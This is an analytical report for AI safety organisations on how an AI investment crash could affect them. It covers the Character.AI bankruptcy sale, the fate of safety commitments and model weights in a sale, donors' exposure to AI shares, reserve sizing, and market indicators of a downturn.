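Character.AI, which former Google researchers founded in 2021, filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. Character.AI was losing $8–9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. If a frontier lab went bankrupt, its commitments and model weights would go through the same kind of process, although Character.AI isn't a frontier lab and the dispute over its sale concerned privacy and children.

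In November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for everything not covered by a separate licence for Disney. Smirks and Pangs was one day old, and its contract named no parent company or investors. Character.AI later disclosed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bidder (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

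*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contract that the two companies signed on 16 November. Character.AI's promises about users' consent and age checks expired when the sale closed. The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules after that point, and wanted a court order that imposed no duties it hadn't agreed to. In 2025 Character.AI had voluntarily stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Under these terms, the new owner could have dropped that policy.

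Forty state attorneys general asked for protections within days of the bankruptcy, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026), and 42 objected to the sale in November. They complained that the buyer could resell the data and that bidders had received information about safety failures that the court did not have, as the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) explains.

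Their main legal argument was that a bankrupt company must still obey state law when it manages its property (Athrappully, 2026, *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information*). They also asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data, citing cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). In 2022, for example, the commission ordered WW International to destroy any models built with data from children under 13.

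Character.AI announced the auction result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won with a bid worth over $32 million, and the sale now excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. The exclusion suggests the objections had some effect, although the company didn't give a reason for it. Character.AI also said the buyer was committed to high safety and privacy standards, which is another voluntary promise.

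The court still has to approve the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close it around 31 December. Chatbot safety laws take effect in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut on 1 January, according to Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states*. The buyer can't avoid those laws by leaving them out of its contract.

Only 50 days passed between the bankruptcy filing and the auction. A safety organisation that started looking for a bankruptcy lawyer after a lab filed would probably be too late.

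### Promises, testing agreements and model weights in a sale

If a buyer acquires all of a lab's shares, the company and its contracts normally continue under a new owner. In a bankruptcy sale, the buyer more often picks the assets it wants and leaves the rest.

| | Buyer acquires the whole company | Buyer acquires assets in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safety commitments | Continue until the new owner changes them | End unless the buyer adopts them |
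| Testing agreement | Usually continues, unless it allows an exit after a change of owner | Moves to the buyer only if the buyer wants it |
| Duties under state and federal law | Continue | Apply to the seller while it operates, and to the buyer if the law covers it |
| Model weights | Stay with the company | Go to the buyer, and perhaps to others under licence |

A bankrupt American company can reject a contract that both sides still have to perform. Rejection counts as a breach, so an evaluator could claim damages, but it would struggle to put a price on losing free access. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled, in a dispute over a trademark licence, that rejection doesn't take back rights the company has already granted. An evaluator should obtain its rights at signing, including ownership of its tools and permission to keep and publish results, because a promise of access next year is much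 less secure.

A lab might want to promise that a government institute will take custody of its weights if the lab goes bankrupt, but American courts often refuse to enforce clauses that take property from a company because of its bankruptcy. A clause that applied once most of the security team had left might be easier to enforce, but a lawyer would have to check it.

Without a special rule, the weights are property that the company should sell for the best price it can get. More than one party may end up with them, because a licence can include a copy. A foreign buyer of a frontier model would probably face a national-security review, while an unknown domestic buyer might not.

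California's SB 53 probably wouldn't cover a new company that only bought a frontier model's weights, because the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The draft testing act avoids this gap by passing its duties to whoever acquires the weights.

Some deals avoid both kinds of sale. In 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hired its founders and some of its researchers. An evaluator under contract with Character.AI would have kept its access to the company but lost contact with many of the people who built the models. A frontier lab in trouble would probably attract a deal like this, or a large buyer, before it reached an auction.

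An evaluator with an unpaid bill can address the bankruptcy court as a creditor, but a campaign group with no financial claim may not get a hearing. The American Bankruptcy Institute notes that even a state's right to be heard may be questioned if it is enforcing a law but has no clear financial stake.

### What other partners can require of a lab

State attorneys general have the best record so far. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to Character.AI's parent company and other AI developers to demand safeguards, including safety tests before release and keeping safety decisions separate from efforts to raise revenue, according to The Epoch Times' *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*. Such letters aren't binding, but states can also sue for court orders. Kentucky is seeking a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits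 in its chatbot case, as Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports.

A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits, but states can still enforce laws that protect the public. They can't, however, collect a fine ahead of other creditors. Attorneys general from both parties want to keep this enforcement authority. In November 2025, 36 of them opposed a federal attempt to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). But their chatbot cases mainly concern children and consumers, so a safety group would have to help them understand dangerous capabilities.

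Cloud companies have more direct control, because they often run the machines that store a lab's weights. They are unlikely to use it during a boom. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity arrives, and few suppliers would risk losing such a customer over safety. SpaceXAI also builds rival models, so Anthropic would have reason to distrust any conditions it set. In a crash, a cloud company could be left holding the weights of a lab that had stopped paying. A safety organisation could ask the big cloud companies now who would guard those files and who could copy them. Chipmakers have less control than cloud companies once they have delivered the chips.

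Lenders can write conditions into a loan, and a lab that badly needs the money can't easily refuse them. Lenders should want labs to have good security, because a lab whose weights have been stolen is less likely to repay. But they also want labs to earn revenue, so they would probably oppose delaying a release. Insurers can demand safeguards only from labs that want cover, and some would rather avoid the risk. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers would be more useful partners if a law or a lender required labs to buy insurance.

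Safety auditors can see only what a contract or a law lets them see. Financial auditors must report any substantial doubt that a company can survive the next year, which would help in a crash. If a lab publishes its accounts, a testing group could check them for that warning.

Anthropic's listing gives outsiders more information but little control. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. A trust set up to protect the company's mission elects three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold 51% of the shareholder votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders will probably control has to agree, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Zvi adds that the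 founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Index funds might buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year, according to an estimate in Business Today, but they couldn't outvote the founders.

Securities regulators can punish false statements to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. The filing's warnings also protect Anthropic, because an investor who has read that AI could cause an existential catastrophe will find it harder to claim ignorance. Safety groups can still compare later filings with Anthropic's public statements and report any contradiction to the regulator.

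Government AI institutes don't need the labs' money, and they can work with classified information. But the labs grant much of their access voluntarily, so a lab's new owner could end it. Remmelt argued in 2025 that the US was demolishing its institute, and that this was a sign that working from the inside had failed. The US institute has survived under new names, but the changes show how much it depends on whoever is in government.

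Only legislators can create new duties for every lab. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors in both parties, but they sit on a committee that doesn't handle bankruptcy. A rule on selling model weights in bankruptcy would need supporters on the judiciary committees too.

Unions can bargain over how employers use AI, as Hollywood's writers did in their 2023 strike, but they have few members inside the labs. They can also strengthen a complaint to a public official. Labour leaders joined non-profits and philanthropists in asking California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI's restructuring, according to techyes' *A new petition against OpenAI has been filed to the California AG*. Unions disagree about the industry, and construction unions often support data centres because their members build them.

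The table compares what these partners could require of a lab. Most of the entries for a crash rest on argument rather than evidence. The entry for attorneys general is the exception, but its evidence comes from one small company that failed while investment in the industry was still growing.

| Partner | Continued boom | Crash with continued progress | Crash with a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and chip companies | Very little from prized customers | Secure storage of weights if bills go unpaid | Same, though spare chips make any customer valuable |
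| Lenders | Few conditions while lenders compete | Security checks and incident reports in return for new loans | Control of some assets after a default |
| Insurers | Safeguards from labs that want cover | More, if lenders or laws require cover | Little, if labs cancel their policies |
| Auditors | Whatever contracts and laws allow | Same, plus warnings about survival | Same |
| Shareholders and securities regulators | Accurate statements to investors | Disclosure of money trouble; more lawsuits | Mostly lawsuits over past claims |
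| Government AI institutes | Voluntary tests | Tests as a condition of public aid | Records and methods for a recovery |
| State attorneys general | Court orders and settlements | Same, plus conditions on a sale | Same |
| Legislators | Testing and reporting, if a bill passes | Testing, and rules for selling weights | Rules that apply when progress resumes |
| Unions | Limits on AI use at some employers | Protection for workers, rarely tests of models | Protection for laid-off staff |

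For most safety organisations, state attorneys general are the best place to start, because they can act in all three scenarios without a new law. A few early conversations with lenders and cloud companies are also worthwhile, since their position would strengthen most in a crash.

### What a wider coalition costs

A lab may withdraw access from a group that campaigns against it. Suppose the hypothetical testing group joins a public campaign against Lab A's next model, and its director thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab will end the contract over it. Ten of the group's people work with Lab A, so the expected loss is the work of 3 people, the same as the expected loss from Lab B in a crash. The group might instead give technical advice to an attorney general and leave campaigning to an organisation that has no lab contracts.

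Partners can also change a safety group's aim. The states' objections to the Character.AI sale focused on private chats, children and the buyer's identity, because consumer law covers those things. A safety group that joined a similar case could help win strong privacy terms and still see a dangerous model go to a careless owner. It should decide beforehand which term it needs and leave if its partners trade that term away.

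Some possible allies want less AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as copyright, electricity prices or religious belief. Remmelt thinks lasting reform requires agreement among civic groups that often oppose each other, and that the safety field lacks people experienced in bringing them together. He also warns that some of these groups may refuse to work with the field, because safety researchers and funders cooperated with the labs while neglecting communities that AI had already harmed. He proposes funding a movement outside AI safety. That would avoid some of the distrust, but the funders would have little say over what the movement asked for.

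A narrow agreement is easier to manage. Privacy groups, safety groups and unions could all support one bill on the sale of failed AI companies. It could require consent before a company sells private chats, impose safety duties on anyone who buys the weights, and require early payment of wages owed to staff. The partners wouldn't need to agree about superintelligence or about whether AI art is theft.

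### If the labs still hold the dangerous systems

One objection is that the labs would still have the most dangerous systems after a crash. Leicht expects the big developers to keep most of the computing power and people they need. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share offering, according to Zvi, enough to cover its payments to SpaceXAI, and nothing else, for three and a half years. If progress continues, a safety organisation that has cut its ties with the labs will know less about the systems it worries about. An attorney general can demand documents but can't judge a new model without people who know how to test it.

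This is a strong reason to keep working with the labs, but not to rely on their informal promises, because a lab that keeps its models through a crash can still cancel a testing agreement to save time. Anthropic's computing commitments are also about six times the cash it had on hand, so even a rich lab could get into financial trouble if its revenue fell for several years.

The systems might also change owners. Character.AI's app and models, its staff and a licence to its technology are going to different places within three months of the bankruptcy filing. Evaluators who know only the lab's management would have to start again with each new owner. They would be more likely to keep track of the models if they also knew the researchers who built them, the cloud company that stored them and the officials who could object to the sale.

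## Protecting budgets that depend on AI wealth

Many of the field's largest donors hold AI shares, so a safety group that no longer relies on the labs for access can still depend on the labs' share prices to pay its staff.

### Who pays, and how much of the money is in AI shares

Coefficient Giving gave over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so the couple supplied roughly four-fifths. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

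*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported in September that Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimate of $1 billion for AI safety would be half of that total, and may be too high. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026 because he would rather create organisations that can absorb more money later.

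Outsiders can't easily tell how much of Moskovitz's fortune is still in shares of Facebook's parent company, Meta. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2025 he reportedly moved a stake worth about $500 million into a non-profit vehicle. Anthropic's valuation has risen more than twentyfold since then. If the vehicle still holds those shares, they could be worth several billion dollars, even after dilution.

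The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is easier to trace. It owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion at the company's March valuation. The foundation plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, which is less than 0.5% of the stake. It could keep giving that much each year even if OpenAI lost half its value, as long as it could still sell some of its shares.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites an estimate from early 2026 that each founder held about 1.8% of the company. Anthropic closed its first day of trading valued at $1.76 trillion. At that valuation, the seven pledges would be worth about $175 billion, though the true figure is lower because Anthropic has issued more shares since the estimate. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent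 of its stock* reports that about half the staff also take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity.

Anthropic has committed another 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. According to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*, the fund can't pay for lobbying or political campaigns, so a group that drafts legislation may not qualify. If the board agrees, the fund's stake can grow by two percentage points for every 50% rise in Anthropic's valuation, so the fund would grow fastest in a boom.

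| Source | Size | Share in AI companies | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $2 billion in 2026, all causes | Unclear; Meta and probably Anthropic | Giving now |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion planned for 2026, from a stake of about $220 billion | Nearly all | Giving now; larger sums require share sales |
| Anthropic's founders | Up to about $175 billion pledged | Nearly all of the pledged wealth | Mostly locked up until late 2027 |
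| Anthropic's staff | No public total | Nearly all of the pledged wealth | Sales in stages since November 2026 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $88 billion | All | No grants to AI safety announced |

AI safety will get only part of this money. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding and don't mention AI safety. Anthropic's example of how it might use its own fund is about AI's effects on jobs, and many effective altruists give to global health.

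Labs also fund some safety research directly, but on a much smaller scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up in 2023.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share and closed at $97 on the first day, according to The National. The stock fell steeply the next day. Donors who hold the stock can now sell it without waiting for a private sale, but most can't sell everything at once.

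Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. To sell the rest, they must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before the sale.

Suppose an employee has pledged 100,000 shares. Selling 10,000 at $97 would have raised $970,000. If the price halves before the results, the next 35,000 will raise $1.7 million instead of $3.4 million, and the employee can do little about it. A charity that had budgeted for the higher figure would face a shortfall even if the donor broke no promise.

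The founders must wait longer. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that they can transfer up to 29% of their holdings once Anthropic publishes its first-quarter 2027 results or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first. The rest is generally locked up until the third-quarter results or for a year, whichever is shorter. The two dates are mid-May and mid-November 2027 at the latest.

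Safety organisations are already planning around this money. Smith cites an estimate from May that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending 10% of that each year would amount to nearly $40 billion annually. But OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, and Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much Coefficient would receive. Berger's March letter described plans to hire about 70 people in 2026 and prepare for faster growth in the next two years. He admitted in a footnote that expecting recent trends to continue, as he had begun to do with AI progress, can drive a bubble.

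### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The AI safety field lost a major donor over a few days in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had launched the Future Fund that February to reduce risks to humanity's long-term future, including risks from AI. The fund aimed to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million.

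In early November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, and billions of dollars turned out to be missing. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. It is unclear how much of the $160 million was never paid, but grantees also lost the much larger sums they had expected in later years. Some had already hired people or turned down other funding.

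Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money. A bankruptcy court can take back gifts made up to two years before the filing, a power known as clawback. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's new managers also sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million in payments. The Alignment Research Center, a small research non-profit, said it would return its $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

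Others froze hiring, set aside money they had already received, or applied for emergency grants. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) invited applications from groups that had lost FTX funding, but it also paused most new commitments in this area while it worked out how much stricter its grantmaking had to be. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, so the field's two biggest donors both became poorer that year, for largely separate reasons.

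A donor's successful investments don't help its grantees if creditors have the first claim on them. FTX had put $500 million into Anthropic, and its bankruptcy managers raised $884 million by selling shares from that stake in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). The proceeds went to FTX's customers.

Anthropic's donors are in a better position than Bankman-Fried was. The company has real revenue, and Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares even if the industry collapsed. This applies to gifts from employees, but grants from the Public Benefit Fund come from a company that Anthropic owns, so creditors might challenge recent ones if Anthropic went bankrupt.

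The remaining risk is that donors will have less to give. This could happen without fraud, and it could affect several donors at once.

### The case for holding AI shares anyway

Some donors keep AI shares on purpose. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran described the reasoning in 2017 and called it mission hedging. A donor who does this invests so as to have more money in the scenarios where each donated dollar does more good. Her example was a foundation that fights climate change and buys shares in oil companies. If the oil business booms, climate change gets worse, but the foundation has more money to fight it.

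Let *m* be the good done per dollar and *W* the donor's wealth. The expected good is

E[*mW*] = E[*m*] × E[*W*] + Cov(*m*, *W*)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if wealth tends to be high when money does the most good. Two investments with the same average return can therefore do very different amounts of good.

Suppose a boom and a bust are equally likely. A holding in AI shares will be worth 2.0 in a boom and 0.5 in a bust, which averages 1.25. A steady holding will be worth 1.25 either way. The results depend on when a dollar does more good:

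| | *m* is 1.5 in a boom, 0.5 in a bust | *m* is 0.5 in a boom, 1.5 in a bust |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | (1.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 1.625 | (0.5 × 2.0 + 1.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.875 |
| Steady holding | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The covariance is +0.375 in the first case and −0.375 in the second. In the second case, a mission hedger should avoid AI shares and look for assets that gain value when those shares fall.

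Money for AI safety could be more valuable in a boom, because faster AI progress would increase the danger and leave less time to reduce it. The forum writer who warned in 2024 that AI shares could halve also expected AI companies to grow from about 5% of the stock market to more than half if AI transformed the economy. Donors who had avoided those companies would then miss over 90% of the possible returns in the scenarios he cared about most.

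One reply was that the gains could come too late for donors to spend, because AI shares might soar only a few months before a catastrophe. Another commenter thought that people who are pessimistic about solving the technical problem should plan for a crash that gives more time to solve it, and hold investments that would do well in that case.

A dollar would also probably go further in a bust. In a boom, safety groups compete for staff with labs that Coefficient Giving says can pay millions of dollars a year, while a crash would make researchers and computing time cheaper. Other donors would also have less to give in a crash. If the whole field had four times as much wealth to spend in a boom as in a bust, and its results grew with the square root of its spending, the next dollar would do twice as much good in the bust. Spending it in the boom would then be better only if the danger from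 AI made money more than twice as useful at that time.

Berger writes in his letter, though, that funding still falls well short of the opportunities in Coefficient's areas, which is evidence against a glut of money. He runs an organisation that raises money from donors, so he may have an incentive to say this, but he has also seen far more grant applications than most people.

The case for mission hedging is weaker if AI keeps improving after a crash. If this happens in two out of three busts, as in the earlier example odds, and *m* stays at 1.5 in those busts, then in the first column of the table AI shares yield 1.79 and the steady holding yields 1.67. The advantage of AI shares shrinks from 30% to about 7%.

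This assumes that AI shares and the steady holding have the same average return. If the steady holding were worth only 1.0, AI shares would be the better choice unless a dollar did more than twice as much good in a bust as in a boom. An investor who is confident that AI shares will beat the market can therefore justify holding them even if they think money does somewhat more good in a bust.

Nobody has measured *m* in either state, so the dispute is a matter of judgement. But the field as a whole is already heavily invested in AI shares, so a new donor who wants to help in every scenario can add more by holding something else.

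### The conflict of interest

Critics object to donors holding AI shares even if the calculations support it. A donor who owns a large part of a lab will lose money if the government stops the lab from releasing its models. One commenter on the 2024 forum post compared safety donors who own AI shares to animal welfare donors who invest in factory farms. Holding the shares in a charitable fund removes the personal profit, but the commenter thought donors would still be biased because they want billions to give away.

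Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, gives examples of how this bias might affect grants. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Neither statement is enough to show whether Coefficient is biased, since a funder may reject a campaign for a pause simply because it disagrees with the campaign. However, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

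The problem is worst for organisations that judge the labs. Anthropic's February policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of non-profits that might review it. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, accepts money from labs. In March, Transformer found no published policy on donations from lab employees at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

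The forum writer answered that selling would cost too much. He worried about bias and lost credibility, but he didn't think they would reduce the money's usefulness by about 90%, which is what it would take to offset the returns he expected. This argument is reasonable for research grants, where a biased donor may pick the wrong project but the results can still be good. It is much weaker for an evaluator, because a report that nobody trusts has little value however well funded it is.

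Donors can reduce the conflict by giving up control of the grants as well as the profit, for example by letting an independent panel choose the recipients. At Anthropic, a pledge can instead increase a donor's influence inside the lab. According to Zvi, a special class of shares gives employees votes on certain matters almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

### How large a reserve a grantee needs

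A grantee can't settle the argument about mission hedging, but it can work out what a fall in AI wealth would cost. The calculation needs four numbers:

reserve = annual budget × share from AI-linked donors × expected fall in their gifts × years of cover

A group with an annual budget of $4 million might get 60% of it, or $2.4 million, from donors whose wealth depends on AI. If those gifts halved, the group would lose $1.2 million a year and would need $2.4 million to cover the loss for two years.

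The 50% fall is an assumption, so the group should also test a worse one. If its AI-linked donors stopped giving altogether, as FTX did, two years of cover would take $4.8 million. But if the group could cut its costs by $400,000 a year without losing important staff, it would need only $1.6 million to cover two years of halved donations. The two-year period is also a judgement, and should be long enough to find new donors or close some projects properly.

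A group that put aside 10% of its budget each year would take six years to save a reserve of $2.4 million. It would do better to ask a donor for the reserve as a separate grant now, while AI fortunes are still large. Some donors dislike giving money that will sit in a bank. Their objection is reasonable if the next two years matter most, because $2.4 million could instead pay for more than half a year of the group's current work.

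Cash and short-term government debt are the right places to keep a reserve. During November's sell-off in AI shares, bitcoin fell to its lowest price in more than two years and gold to its lowest in more than a year, The National reported. A reserve held in either would have shrunk just as donors were getting poorer. For the same reason, a charity that receives AI shares as a gift should normally sell them straight away.

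### Alternatives to a large reserve

Multi-year grants reduce the reserve a group needs only if the donor pays in advance or signs a binding contract. An informal letter promising three years of support does not reduce it. If the group receives half of its AI-linked income for the next two years up front, the exposed part falls to $1.2 million a year, and the reserve needed also falls to $1.2 million.

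Selling shares early leaves the risk with the donor. A donor who has promised $1.2 million a year for two years can sell $2.4 million of shares now and set the cash aside, but gives up any gain those shares might have made. In 2025 Anthropic let long-serving staff sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Staff who sold at that valuation missed most of the very large rise that followed on those shares. But a donor only has to sell enough to cover the promises, and can keep the rest in AI shares if mission hedging still seems right.

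A wider donor base takes the longest to build. If the group cut the AI-linked share of its budget from 60% to 40%, it would need $1.6 million. The new donors' money also has to be less dependent on AI. Ten engineers at three labs are no safer than one if they all hold AI shares. Coefficient has more donors than it used to, but a grantee that gets all its money from Coefficient still depends on one organisation's decision. Governments, older foundations with mixed investments and small monthly donors are less exposed to AI, although an economy-wide crash would hurt them too.

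| Method | Reserve still needed in the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve alone | $2.4 million | Money sits idle during a boom |
| Half of AI-linked income paid two years ahead | $1.2 million | Few donors pay so far in advance |
| Donors sell shares to cover two years of promises | None for those promises | Donors miss later gains, and some can't sell yet |
| AI-linked share cut to 40% | $1.6 million | Slow, and new donors may hold the same shares |

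The methods work well together. If 40% of the group's funding were AI-linked and half of that were paid two years ahead, it would need a reserve of only $800,000, which it could build in two years by saving 10% of its budget each year.

A grantee should arrange the advance payment first, because it is the only one of these steps that can be settled in a single conversation. Anthropic employees will be able to sell another 35% of their shares after the company's first results, probably early in 2027. A group hoping for some of that money should ask the donor before then whether they will sell at once, and should leave the gift out of its budget until the cash arrives.

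## Recognising when the scenario has changed

A group with a reserve has to decide when to spend it, and a group with a ready proposal has to decide when to call its sponsors. They will waste money and goodwill if they treat every price fall as a crash in investment, but they may lose a year if they wait until nobody can dispute the crash.

Four groups of indicators can help. The table gives credit and capital spending separate rows because they arrive at different speeds.

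| Indicator | What it shows | When it arrives | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | What investors will pay for future profits | At once | Interest rates and scandals move prices too |
| Credit | What lenders charge AI companies | Daily | A company with too much debt can fail while demand for AI grows |
| Capital spending | Purchases of chips and data centres | About a month after each quarter ends | Late deliveries look like cuts, and old contracts hide new ones |
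| Labs' revenue, losses and cash | Whether labs can pay for their next models | A month or more after each quarter, or through leaks | Accounting charges, and customers who merely switch labs |
| Capability measures | Whether new models can do more | Weeks or months after a release | Today's models reflect spending from a year or more ago |

### Share prices

Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% from their peak on 6 October to 20 November. The Nasdaq Composite fell 17.9% and the broader S&P 500 fell 11.6%, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. Nvidia's fall exaggerates the wider problem because some of the company's troubles are its own, including the scandal around Jensen Huang and an investigation of its accounts, so an index is a better gauge than any one company's shares.

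The starting date of a comparison also matters. An index of chipmakers fell 6.4% on 4 December, but The Business Times reported that it was still up 32% for the year.

Anthropic's listing shows how much a headline can depend on the starting price. The company sold shares at $83 on 19 November. They reached $115.10 that day and closed at $88.91 the next. That close was 8.5% below the first day's, 23% below the high, and 7% above the offer price. The Business Times' *Nasdaq slides as Nvidia, OpenAI fuel fresh AI jitters on Wall Street* reported that the shares were down 6.6% on the morning of 4 December, but they ended the day up 4.1%.

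The Nasdaq-100, which covers the exchange's 100 largest non-financial companies, had a similar reversal. On 25 November it fell to about 24,900, more than 20% below its October record of 31,361, before closing at 26,047, 17% below the record (The Business Times, 2026, *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide*). By 4 December it was near 26,910, 14% below the record, according to *Nvidia Aktie* (2026), a German market report.

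Some of the reported causes of the fall threaten investment more than others. A scandal at Nvidia needn't stop anyone from building data centres, but a shortage of affordable finance could. A strategist at the bank Julius Baer told The National that expensive financing was already limiting what investors would pay even for companies with strong results.

### Credit

A credit default swap insures against a borrower failing to repay. Its price is an annual premium in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The swaps to watch most closely this autumn have been those on the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and has borrowed heavily to buy them.

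On 25 November, five-year insurance on CoreWeave's debt cost 1,314 basis points, according to *KI-Schulden* (2026), a German report on AI companies' debts. Insuring $1 million of debt therefore cost $131,400 a year. One can turn this into a rough probability of default by assuming that lenders would lose 60% of their money:

- chance per year: 13.14% / 60% = 21.9%
- chance within five years: 1 − e^(−5 × 0.219) = 67%

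This is close to the 68% that *KI-Schulden* gives. If lenders would lose 80% instead, the five-year chance of default drops to 56%. Like the probabilities from option prices, these figures include what investors charge for bearing the risk, so they probably overstate the true chance.

Data vendors disagree too, so a threshold has to specify which vendor's data it uses. For the same week in October, ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026) found CoreWeave swap prices from 1,038 to 1,194.5 basis points. The rise to November's price is 27% from the lower figure and 10% from the higher one.

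The stress has spread beyond CoreWeave, though unevenly. Between mid-October and 25 November, the premium rose from about 288 to 356 basis points for Oracle and from 424 to 501 for the investment company SoftBank. Alphabet's was only 94, which implies about an 8% chance of default within five years.

The yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds rose from about 15% to 18%, and changes in general interest rates don't explain the rise. Over roughly the same period, the ten-year US Treasury yield barely moved. It was about 5.2% in mid-October, and finanzen.at's *Stock Market Midday, Dec. 4* (2026) put it at 5.1%.

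But the price of default insurance reflects the risk that a company won't repay its debts, not the demand for its product. CoreWeave's revenue had more than doubled in a year, and Nvidia has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until 2032 (The Daily Upside, *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*). If CoreWeave went bankrupt, somebody would probably keep its data centres running.

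### Capital spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, also tracked their spending plans for 2026, which came to at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion at the end of October. The midpoint of the range fell by 0.3% between July and October, the period when AI shares started to fall.

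Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, below the $50 billion it had planned, but this small reduction wasn't a retreat from AI investment. The company blamed suppliers who delivered computing capacity late, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Alphabet's finance chief still expected a large increase in spending in 2027. Bank of America thought the biggest cloud companies might spend as much as $1.16 trillion that year (LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026)).

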